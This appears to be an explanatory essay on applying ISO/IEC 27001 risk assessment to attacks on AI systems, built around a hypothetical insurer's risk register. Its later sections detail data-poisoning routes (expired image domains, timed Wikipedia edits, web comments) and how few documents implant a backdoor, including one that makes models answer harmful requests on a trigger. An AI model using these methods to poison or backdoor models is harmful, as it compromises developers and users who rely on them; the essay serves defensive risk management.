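# ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment applied to attacks on AI systems

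## What does ISO/IEC 27001 require, and how can a machine-learning model be attacked?

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it, and organisations of any size or trade can adopt it. An organisation that follows it finds the risks to its information, judges how likely and serious they are, decides what to do about them, and keeps checking the result. The standard grew out of BS 7799-2, a British standard from 1998. The current text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is the third edition, following editions in 2005 and 2013. An amendment in February 2024 added climate change to the issues an organisation must consider but did not change the risk process.

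Machine-learning systems are open to attacks of their own. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, work out what that data contained, copy the model by sending it queries, or feed it inputs designed to mislead it. Some of these attacks require only the access that any customer has. The risk process in ISO/IEC 27001 does not depend on a particular technology, so an organisation can apply the same steps to these attacks as to a burglary or a fire.

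### The management system

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and controls by which an organisation manages risks to its information. It exists to preserve three properties. Confidentiality means that information stays out of reach of anyone, or any process, without authority to have it. Integrity means that the information is accurate and complete. Availability means that those with authority can get at it and use it when they need it. ISO/IEC defined the properties in much these terms in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the family of standards to which ISO/IEC 27001 belongs. The finished overview came out in July 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). (The standards in the family share a main title and go by their numbers.)

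ISO/IEC 27001 contains no definitions of its own and refers users to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 27000. That reference is now less useful because the 2026 edition is no longer a terminology document. *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, from ISO27001security, reports that 12 definitions remain and 65 were deleted. The 2025 draft defined "risk", "risk owner" and "control" but not "residual risk", so an organisation benefits from defining its terms in writing.

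Clauses 4 to 10 hold the requirements, and an organisation that claims conformity may not leave any of them out.

| Clause | Subject | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Work out which internal and external issues, and whose requirements, bear on its information security; fix the scope of the ISMS |
| 5 | Leadership | Have top management set a security policy, make resources available and assign responsibilities |
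| 6 | Planning | Define how it assesses and treats risks; set security objectives; plan changes to the ISMS |
| 7 | Support | Provide resources, competent and informed staff, communication, and control over documents |
| 8 | Operation | Carry out the risk assessments and the treatment plan; control relevant products and services from outside |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, run internal audits, and hold management reviews |
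| 10 | Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements, deal with their causes, and keep improving the ISMS |

The scope in clause 4 may cover a single business unit or site, but when setting it the organisation has to consider how its activities connect with and depend on those of others. This matters for a firm that rents a model or buys its training data. Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Retraining a model on new data could be such a change, but the organisation has to decide what counts as significant.

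All of these are requirements on a management system. ISO/IEC (2022) says on its public page about the standard that conforming means having a system to manage risks to the security of data. An independent body can certify that system, but the certificate does not guarantee any particular product. The standard also prescribes no method for rating risks and has no scale, formula or list of threats, so two organisations can rate the same risk differently and both conform.

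### Assessing a risk: clause 6.1.2

An example with invented figures shows how the steps work. A firm has given laptops to 200 sales staff. The laptops hold customer files, and thieves have taken four of them in the past two years.

Before it rates any risks, the firm has to set its risk criteria, including rules for carrying out assessments and for deciding which risks are acceptable. Suppose it rates likelihood from 1 (rarer than once in twenty years) through 2 (once in five to twenty years) and 3 (once in one to five years) to 4 (more than once a year). It rates consequences from 1 (a small expense) to 4 (a threat to the firm's survival), multiplies the two ratings, and treats any risk that scores 6 or more. Multiplying the ratings is common, and the standard allows it but doesn't require it. Clause 6.1.2 does require repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".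 Scales tied to years and named harms help with that, because next year's assessor might well interpret the words "low" and "high" differently if the firm used only those.

The firm then identifies its risks by asking how the information in scope could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. The theft of one computer can create several risks. The thief may read the customer files, which is a loss of confidentiality. A quotation stored only on that computer is gone, which is a loss of availability. If the browser has stored a password, the thief might also alter records on the firm's server, which is a loss of integrity.

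Each risk needs a risk owner, the person with the accountability and authority to manage it. The risk owner for the customer files is plausibly the sales director, who can decide what staff carry with them. The technician who installs software on the laptops knows more about disks but has no say in that decision.

Next, the firm analyses each risk by separately judging its consequences and likelihood, which people easily confuse. To judge the consequences, the firm assumes that the event has happened. If a thief reads the files, the firm must write to its customers and will probably lose some contracts, so it scores the consequences 3. For likelihood, the clause requires a realistic estimate. Thieves take two laptops a year, but most of them want the hardware. If the firm estimates that one thief in four looks at the disk, the files are exposed about once in two years, which also scores 3.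 Multiplying the two scores gives 9. Loss of work that exists nowhere else happens with nearly every theft and does moderate harm, so it scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, giving 8. The cost of a replacement laptop scores 4 times 1, or 4.

This result depends heavily on the one-in-four figure, which the firm has no record to support. If only one thief in fifty looks at the disk, exposure falls to once in 25 years and the score drops from 9 to 3, below the threshold for treatment. The process requires the firm to make such an assessment and keep documented information about it, but cannot supply the missing evidence.

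Evaluation is the last step of clause 6.1.2. The firm compares the scores with its criteria and ranks the risks that need treatment, with exposed files first and lost work second. It can accept the cost of new laptops. Organisations usually record the outcome in a risk register, a list of risks with their owners, ratings and treatments, although the clause requires only documented information, in no particular form.

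### Treating a risk: clause 6.1.3

Risk treatment begins with a choice among four options that practitioners generally recognise: avoid the risk by giving up the activity, modify it with controls, share it with another party such as an insurer, or retain it. The firm could avoid exposing customer files by keeping them off laptops, but its sales staff work in places without a connection, so it chooses controls.

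A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. The firm must determine every control its chosen option needs, and it may design controls itself or take them from any source. It chooses disk encryption, remote wiping of missing machines, and automatic backup.

The firm only then compares its controls with Annex A, the standard's reference list, to check that it has left out nothing necessary. In this case, the comparison shows that it overlooked an inventory of assets, without which it cannot tell whether all 200 laptops are encrypted. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), from the International Accreditation Forum, the association of bodies that accredit certifiers, states that the comparison might reveal no omissions, but that if it does reveal one, the organisation has to update its treatment plan and implement the missing control.

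Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation uses its risks to determine which controls are necessary, then checks those controls against Annex A. This order matters for AI systems because the necessary treatment for an attack on a model may not appear in Annex A. The organisation still has to adopt that treatment, but it may never notice the gap if it uses Annex A only as a checklist.

The firm records its choices in the Statement of Applicability, which must list the necessary controls, justify each one, state whether it is in place, and justify leaving out any control in Annex A. The firm rents no cloud services, for instance, so it can exclude the control on cloud services and give that as its reason. It lists encryption as necessary and cites the risk of exposed files as the justification. If a third of the laptops are not yet encrypted, the firm must state that in the document. Because a listed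 control may not be in place yet, a customer or auditor should check the implementation entry as well as the name of the control.

Finally, the clause requires the firm to draw up a risk treatment plan and have the risk owners approve it and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment. Encryption does not reduce theft, and a thief can still read the files on a machine that was unlocked when it was taken or had its password taped to the lid. The firm judges that this will happen less than once in twenty years, so likelihood falls to 1. The consequence stays at 3, which gives a new score of 3, below the threshold, and the sales director accepts this residual risk.

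The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27000 states that risk treatment ideally continues until the risk is acceptable to the organisation. Since the organisation also writes the acceptance criteria, ISO/IEC 27001 sets no limit on the risk it may accept. A firm with lenient criteria and a complete set of documents can conform while carrying risks that a more cautious competitor would refuse. This is reasonable for a standard that has to suit both hospitals and bakeries, but an outsider learns little from a firm's conformity without seeing its criteria.

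### Annex A and the companion standards

Annex A of the 2022 edition groups 93 controls into four themes, with 37 organisational controls, 8 people controls and 48 split between the physical and technological themes. The 2013 edition had 114 controls in 14 groups. According to IAF, 11 of the current controls are new, 58 are updates and 24 merge older ones, so most of the reduction comes from merging.

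ISO published the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 on 25 October 2022. IAF gave certified organisations until 31 October 2025 to move to it, after which certificates against the 2013 edition lapsed. IAF expected that the effect on organisations with a working ISMS "need not be significant", since most of the changes outside Annex A were editorial.

Each entry in Annex A has only a number, a name and a short statement of what the control must achieve. The statement on off-site assets, which applies most directly to the stolen laptop, is five words long. ISO/IEC 27002 covers the same 93 controls and adds the purpose of each one and guidance on implementing it. Organizations cannot obtain certification against ISO/IEC 27002 because it contains no requirements.

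ISO/IEC 27005 gives similar guidance on the risk process. ISO/IEC describes it as helping organisations meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001 on information security risks and carry out risk assessment and treatment. Its table of contents closely follows the steps in clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, from describing risks and identifying their owners to producing the Statement of Applicability. It discusses ways to assess likelihood and consequences but does not require a particular one, so the organisation still chooses its own method. Another document in the family, ISO/IEC 27090, gives guidance on threats to AI systems.

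### The life of a model, and where attackers reach it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes an input *x* and computes an output *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer usually sets the parameters by collecting training data, for example a million emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and running a procedure that repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts *θ* to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer fixes the parameters and uses the model on new emails, which is called inference. The training data, parameters and outputs are all information in the standard's sense. The training data may contain personal messages, the parameters may have been expensive to produce, and people act on the outputs.

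*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), also divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. Its diagram includes an arrow from operation back to training, because many organisations keep tuning a model with data gathered while it is in use. This gives outsiders a way to influence training. For example, someone who can only send emails to a spam filter may still affect its next version if the operator trains on those emails.

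In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training data, before or during training, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Some of these attacks create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a mail filter with a backdoor might sort other messages correctly but let through every message that contains a certain unusual phrase.

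An adversarial input attack, also called evasion, happens at inference, when the model's parameters are already fixed. The attacker alters the input *x* so that the model gives a wrong output, for example by respelling a few words of a spam message so that the model labels it "not spam". If integrity means accuracy and completeness, the wrong label is a loss of integrity in the output, even though nobody has tampered with a file or a server.

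Prompt injection also happens at inference. It targets language models, which take text as input and produce text. The attacker puts text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This text may be in a web page or email that the model processes for someone else.

In model extraction, the attacker queries a working model and uses the answers to copy its parameters or behaviour. This breaches the confidentiality of the model itself.

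Two other attacks also work on a finished model but target its training data. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs or parameters, such as an approximate face from a face-recognition system. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

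Attacks differ in how much the attacker needs to know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attack uses only inputs and outputs. This difference affects the "realistic likelihood" in clause 6.1.2, because a model that anybody can download faces different attackers from one that a firm keeps on its own servers.

These names vary across the literature, which can complicate compiling a list of risks from several catalogues. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their own list of eleven attack types with the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST groups what they call model inversion with two related attacks under "reconstruction", while they list all three separately. NIST also sorts attacks partly by the attacker's objective, so the same technique can appear more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues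 read its entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs as describing identical attacks. An organisation that copied every entry into its risk register would count some risks twice. Their own list is sorted by technique and also includes attacks not described here, namely inputs that exhaust computing resources and malicious code hidden in model files.

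## What goes into the risk register for an AI system?

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a firm to identify risks to the information within the scope of its ISMS. The firm therefore has to decide which stages of a model's lifecycle are in scope, and what information they hold, before it lists any attacks on the model.

### Scope: who collected, labelled, trained and hosted

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to sort claims into "pay" and "investigate". It collects the claims itself and pays a contractor to label old ones as honest or fraudulent. It downloads a pre-trained model, tunes it on the labelled claims, and runs the result on rented servers. Every quarter it retrains the model on claims its staff have settled. The insurer also has a chatbot for policyholders, which uses a language model that another company trains and hosts.

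Clause 4.3 requires the insurer to consider its dependencies on outside organisations, including the labelling contractor, the publisher of the pre-trained model and the two hosting companies. ISMS.online's *How to set the scope of the ISMS*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, advises firms to document what is out of scope alongside these dependencies. Otherwise, someone who reads "the claims system" in a scope statement can't tell whether anybody has looked at the labelling.

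When someone else trains the model, the insurer loses control of the training but keeps much of the risk. Once it has downloaded the model, the parameters are information it holds. If somebody planted a backdoor during pre-training, the wrong decisions will appear in the insurer's own claims. The insurer probably can't inspect the original data or find out who labelled it. It should record that lack of evidence in the register, because omitting the risk would make the system look safer than anyone knows it to be.

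When an attack exposes training data, who bears the risk depends on which data it exposes. If an attacker reconstructs text from the pre-training data, the harm falls mostly on the people described in it and on the publisher. The claims used for tuning belong to the insurer, which also owns the risk that they leak. For the rented chatbot, the provider bears most of the risk that someone copies the model. The insurer still has to protect its instructions to the chatbot and the data it sends, and it relies on the chatbot's answers.

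The scope document should also name the base model. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) distinguish attackers by their access and knowledge in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. One of their cases is an attacker who knows the exact model because it is public. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead others trained for the same task, so an attacker could test attacks on a public model before using them against the insurer's.

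### Starting from assets or from events

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 contrasts two ways of finding risks. In the asset-based approach, the assessor asks which threats could exploit which weaknesses in each asset. In the event-based approach, the assessor starts with whoever or whatever could cause harm, then works out what they want and how they might get it. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, an article from the training and certification body PECB, describes event-based work as a high-level analysis that helps to define consequences, and asset-based work as more detailed and better suited to defining likelihood and treatments. In the 2018 edition, the steps for identifying risks began with assets, so an older register probably starts there.

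Suppose the insurer starts from its assets. Reviewing the labels, it notices that nobody checks the contractor's work, so a bribed annotator could mark one kind of fraud as honest. Reviewing the parameter file, it notices that an administrator at the hosting company could copy the file. But this approach easily misses an attack that leaves every asset intact. A claimant can rewrite a false claim until the model outputs "pay" without breaking into anything, and an assessor who reads "claims portal" in the inventory is more likely to ask about passwords and outages than about this attack.

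Starting from events, the insurer might ask how a fraud ring could get false claims paid. The ring could reword the claims, bribe the annotator, or steal a copy of the model to rehearse on. It could also file many small claims that staff settle as honest, knowing that they will enter the next retraining. These routes go through different parts of the system but end in the same loss. This approach depends on somebody thinking of the attacker. Few insurers would imagine a person who wants to know whether a particular policyholder's record was in the training data, so membership inference may never come up. The insurer could also overlook a folder of test claims that half the department can edit.

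BS 7799-3, a British standard on risk management, treats the two approaches as fundamentally identical, according to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*. An event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability, so two complete lists would contain the same risks. In practice nobody finishes either list, and the approaches turn up different risks first. Drata, another seller of compliance software, reports that ISO/IEC 27005 presents them as complementary. For a model, it seems sensible to begin with events, because some attacks affect nothing listed in an ordinary asset inventory, and then go through the assets to find risks the assessors missed.

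The asset-based approach needs one adjustment for models. ISO/IEC 27005 defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an asset or control, and security staff usually look for software flaws that a supplier can patch. According to Bitton and colleagues, attacks on models exploit the inherent possibility of systematically manipulating the model's input. A scanner that searches for missing patches won't find this vulnerability, so the assessor has to enter it by hand for every model.

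### The assets an ordinary inventory omits

An ordinary inventory might list the claims system as two servers, a database and an application. Bitton and colleagues argue that risk tools working at this level miss an important difference. An attacker who changes an arbitrary file may damage only the machine it is on, but changing training data alters the model's decisions wherever the organisation uses them.

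Their own list has 15 assets, drawn from machine-learning platforms at Uber and Google. The first eight are a store of raw data, extraction, validation, preparation, a store of computed features, labelling, feature selection and training. The other seven are the model, a repository of model versions, two kinds of testing before release, a trial on live data, the prediction service and performance monitoring. Most of these are processing steps, but an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment covers risks to information, so the insurer has to work out what information each step holds or changes.

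Bitton and colleagues also compare research systems with production systems. In research, one person typically runs scripts by hand on a single machine with a fixed dataset. A production system uses live data, retrains automatically, and adds parts such as the feature store, the model repository and monitoring. An inventory the insurer drew up during a trial would therefore be out of date by the time the model handled real claims.

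The 2021 list has no entries for the instructions and documents supplied to a language model, but more recent attack catalogues help fill this gap. *Updates* (2025) contains release notes for ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The September 2025 release added techniques for attacking the databases from which a model retrieves documents, and the memory, configuration and tool definitions of AI agents, which are models that can take actions through other software. Each technique targets an asset that an organisation might not have listed.

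For the insurer, the missing assets would include these:

| Asset | In the insurer's systems | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "Honest" or "fraudulent" on each old claim | Change them so that the model learns to pass one kind of fraud |
| Parameters | The tuned model and its earlier versions | Copy them, or substitute an altered file |
| Pre-trained components | The downloaded model | Plant a backdoor before the insurer downloads it |
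| Evaluation sets | Test claims that each new version has to sort correctly | Alter them so that a corrupted version passes |
| System prompts | Standing instructions to the chatbot | Read them to learn the chatbot's limits, or rewrite them |
| Retrieval stores | Policy documents that the chatbot looks up | Add a document that contains instructions to the model |
| User feedback that returns to training | Settled claims and corrections by staff | Supply cases that mislead the next version |

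Evaluation sets are easy to overlook because they never reach a customer. The insurer uses them to decide which version of the model to release, so if an attacker has altered them, its main check for a poisoned model may fail.

### Which property does each attack threaten?

Clause 6.1.2 covers losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the register needs to list each attack under at least one of them. Bitton and colleagues sort threats in nearly the same way, but they use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" and include the copying of models under it.

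| Attack | Main loss | Possible further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Integrity of the training data, and through it of the parameters and outputs | Availability, if the model becomes too inaccurate to use |
| Backdoor | Integrity of the parameters, and of outputs when the trigger is present | Confidentiality, if the planted behaviour discloses data |
| Adversarial input | Integrity of the output | Availability, if wrong outputs are frequent |
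| Prompt injection | Integrity of the output | Confidentiality, if the model reveals data or sends it out through a tool |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality of the parameters or behaviour | Integrity of later outputs, if the attacker uses the copy to prepare adversarial inputs |
| Model inversion | Confidentiality of the training data | None directly |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality of the fact that a record was in the training data | None directly |

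An AI system can lose availability even while its server is running. Bitton and colleagues count a flood of wrong predictions as a denial of service, such as when an intrusion detector raises so many false alarms that it is useless. They also include inputs designed to take the model a long time to process.

How to classify adversarial inputs is open to dispute. Suppose a claimant rewords a false claim and the insurer's model outputs "pay". The model's parameters and training data are unchanged, and the claim on file is exactly what the claimant sent through a portal that any policyholder may use. If integrity only means that nobody has tampered with stored information, the attack hasn't compromised it, and the insurer could leave the attack out of its risk assessment.

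If integrity means accuracy and completeness, the alternative is to treat the output as information in its own right. The output "pay" is inaccurate because of the attack. Bitton and colleagues also classify these attacks as a breach of integrity, but they attribute the breach to the model. The model file has not changed, so their classification treats integrity as a property of the model's behaviour.

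One could reasonably object that both versions stretch the term. A "loss" of integrity suggests that the information was once accurate, but this output was wrong from the start. The argument also seems too broad. A model that misjudges 5% of honest claims produces inaccurate information every day without any attacker, and few security teams would accept responsibility for all of a model's mistakes. Someone who lies on a paper form also creates an inaccurate record, but most firms would call that fraud and send it to another department.

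The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 27005 allows a source of risk to be unintentional or technical, so it doesn't settle the matter and the insurer has to draw the line itself. It could register wrong outputs that somebody causes deliberately and leave the ordinary error rate to the people who manage the model's quality. The term also fits a wrong output more easily when the output becomes a record. Once the claims ledger shows a false claim as approved, the ledger is inaccurate in the ordinary sense. That doesn't help with a system that acts immediately and stores nothing, such as a car that misreads a road sign.

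On balance, the wider reading is better for a register because it adds only one entry, while the narrow reading can exclude an attack that leads directly to payments on false claims. An organisation that adopts the wider reading should record it with its risk criteria so that later assessments classify the attack the same way.

### What the public catalogues record and omit

The insurer can check its list against public catalogues of attacks that others have seen or demonstrated. The catalogues differ in purpose, and none lists the insurer's own assets.

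ATLAS gives the most detail on how attackers work. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, and draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and the techniques used to achieve them. The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Data dated 27 May (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, although the two technique counts may treat sub-techniques differently.

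Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These levels help an assessor separate laboratory results from established threats, but they do not measure likelihood. One incident anywhere is enough to make a technique "realized", even if the system involved was quite unlike the insurer's.

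Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. They say a project involving 16 companies helped develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A register entry that cites ATLAS should state which release it uses, because the catalogue may have changed by the next assessment.

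NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is more useful for naming and classifying attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's objective, so the insurer can fill in the property at risk fairly easily after merging the duplicates that Kiribuchi and colleagues found. The taxonomy doesn't include how often insurers experience these attacks, and it doesn't cover accidental failures.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, includes those failures and criticises ATLAS for largely leaving out problems such as bias and drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes). He adds that an engineer can use ATLAS to identify membership inference but not to estimate the financial loss. His taxonomy groups 53 threats into nine domains, which he links to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and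 to legal and reputational losses. In an ISO/IEC 27001 register, it is cleaner to record legal and reputational losses as consequences, since they follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and classified all of them under its nine domains. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for 7. The other six domains, including poisoning, privacy and adversarial inputs, accounted for only 9 in total. Full coverage is weak evidence for the taxonomy, because nine broad domains can fit almost anything. The paper also gives conflicting date ranges for its sample, 2019–2025 and May–November 2025.

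The small number of attacks on models in that sample doesn't show that such attacks are rare. Huwyler suggests that bias and drift are under-reported because firms don't disclose them. Model extraction and membership inference are probably under-reported too, since their victims may never notice them. The insurer can use the taxonomy to look for missing kinds of risk, but it shouldn't convert the percentages into likelihoods. It would also have to remove duplicates, since copying a model appears under both "Adversarial" and "IP Threat".

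### A usable entry

"Data poisoning" is too vague for a register entry, because nobody can rate its likelihood without knowing who would do it and by what route. The "risk scenario" of ISO/IEC 27005, a chain of events from a first cause to an unwanted consequence, is a better unit. The fraud ring's four routes would become four entries with similar consequences but different likelihoods and treatments. One of them might look like this:

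| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A fraud ring files small false claims that staff settle as honest; the next retraining teaches the model to pass larger claims of the same kind; the insurer pays them |
| Information and property | Training data, parameters and outputs; integrity |
| Source and access needed | Organised claimants who can file claims |
| Weakness | Settled claims enter training without a further check |
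| Who performs the affected steps | The insurer settles claims and retrains; another company runs the servers |
| Existing controls | Staff review claims above a set amount |
| Consequences | Payments on false claims; the cost of retraining from older data |
| Likelihood and evidence | A rating, the reasons for it, and what the insurer doesn't know |
| Level of risk and priority | The result of applying the risk criteria |
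| Catalogue reference | ATLAS, "Poison Training Data", with release and maturity level |
| Risk owner | Head of claims |
| Treatment and residual risk | The chosen controls, the remaining risk, and the owner's acceptance |
| Review trigger | Each retraining, a new base model or a new labelling contractor |

Clause 6.1.2 doesn't require all of these fields. The fields for access, evidence and outside parties are additions that suit models, because an attacker may need only a customer's access and the insurer may know little about how others trained a component.

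The review trigger needs particular care when a model changes every quarter. ISO/IEC 27005 recommends reviewing the organisation's assets and threats as a whole on a longer cycle, and updating individual scenarios and their treatments on a shorter one. The insurer could tie the shorter cycle to retraining and check before each release whether new data, labels or components have changed any scenario in the register.

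## How does data poisoning work, and what limits it?

The fraud ring in the insurer's register gets small false claims settled as honest so that they enter the data for the next retraining. Other poisoning attacks work in much the same way. The attacker writes or alters data so that it ties certain inputs to the output the attacker wants, and puts it where the developer will collect it. The developer trains the model on this data along with the rest, and the parameters adjust to fit the attacker's examples. The effect appears in the finished model, perhaps months later.

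To rate the likelihood of such a scenario, the insurer needs to know how easily bad data could get into the training set and how much of it would change the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that a very large literature assumes that attackers can already modify the training data, and they investigate whether anyone could.

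### What the attacker wants from the model

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which they had corrupted a known share, ε, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

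Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and a varied with model size and training length. The paper proves that if the model responded smoothly to the poison, a would generally be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so that rule isn't safe to use. Whatever the exponent, damage of this kind depends on the share of bad data, which falls as clean data is added.

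An attacker may instead target only a few inputs, such as claims from one repair garage, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a local copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, kept the original captions, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

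A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom, because anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a new input later. It is also harder to notice, since the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

Checking labels by hand may not reveal any of this. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for attacks whose poisoned items would pass a manual check of their labels. The fraud ring's small claims nearly fit this definition, because a reviewer who sees only the file would agree with the label "honest" even though it is false.

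Kiribuchi and colleagues list data poisoning as a single entry, which they match to five in the NIST taxonomy, two of them for clean-label attacks. In a risk register, it is probably enough to record the aim and route of the attack in each scenario and add the NIST name as a reference.

### Routes into the data

Researchers have studied web scraping more than any other route. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. If the domain that hosts an image expires in the meantime, anybody can buy it and serve a different image from the same address. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. But an attack on a chosen label needs images with suitable captions, so the researchers allowed $1,000 for the experiment described above.

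They also bought some of the expired domains themselves and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes at published times, working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot would reach an article. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the text into the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it later. Using past edits, they estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles were open to this attack, with a median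 of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They changed no articles themselves, and they expected editing limits and blocked addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker can often post a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, then ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset.

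| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality rating | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comments, and the attacker can see that beforehand and skip them. By the same figures, roughly 6,300 comments on pages that accept them would be enough, provided that the crawler visits those pages. The real number is likely to be higher, because some sites block automated posting and Graf and colleagues could not see such protection in the stored pages. The number may also differ for other developers, who filter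 their data differently. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, which do not work because their text never reaches the plain text that the model trains on.

There is much less evidence on the other routes:

- **Bought or commissioned data.** Developers often get examples for the later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention this possibility but note that its feasibility is less well studied.
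- **Insiders.** An employee who can edit the dataset doesn't need to get past the filters. The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose assume that the people who maintain a dataset are honest, so they offer no protection here.
- **User feedback.** The fraud ring uses this route. The insurer collects the data itself, which makes it look trustworthy, but the content comes from claimants.
- **A pre-trained model.** The insurer inherits whatever its supplier trained on. Kiribuchi and colleagues list direct tampering with a model separately, as "model poisoning", and an organisation that downloads a model is exposed to both.

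An attacker with access to the labelling contractor could get every poisoned item into the training data, while more than 99% of the items posted as comments on random pages would not make it in. The same attack therefore needs a separate likelihood for each route.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Until 2025, researchers usually stated how much training data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the total. Earlier experiments on language models had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a percentage was the right measure.

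Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and the two smallest sizes also had runs with half and with double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

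The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200 when the trigger was present, and a rise of 50 already makes text visibly worse. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the size of the dataset, n, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the success rate with β poisoned examples:

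success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is 100,000, a dataset 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact values matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples grows.

Their result has limits, most of which they state themselves. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The backdoors were simple. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it switch from English to German, and a third made the fine-tuned models stop refusing requests. They placed the poison directly in the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it there. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the long first phase on general text, survives the full training that a commercial model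 goes through afterwards.

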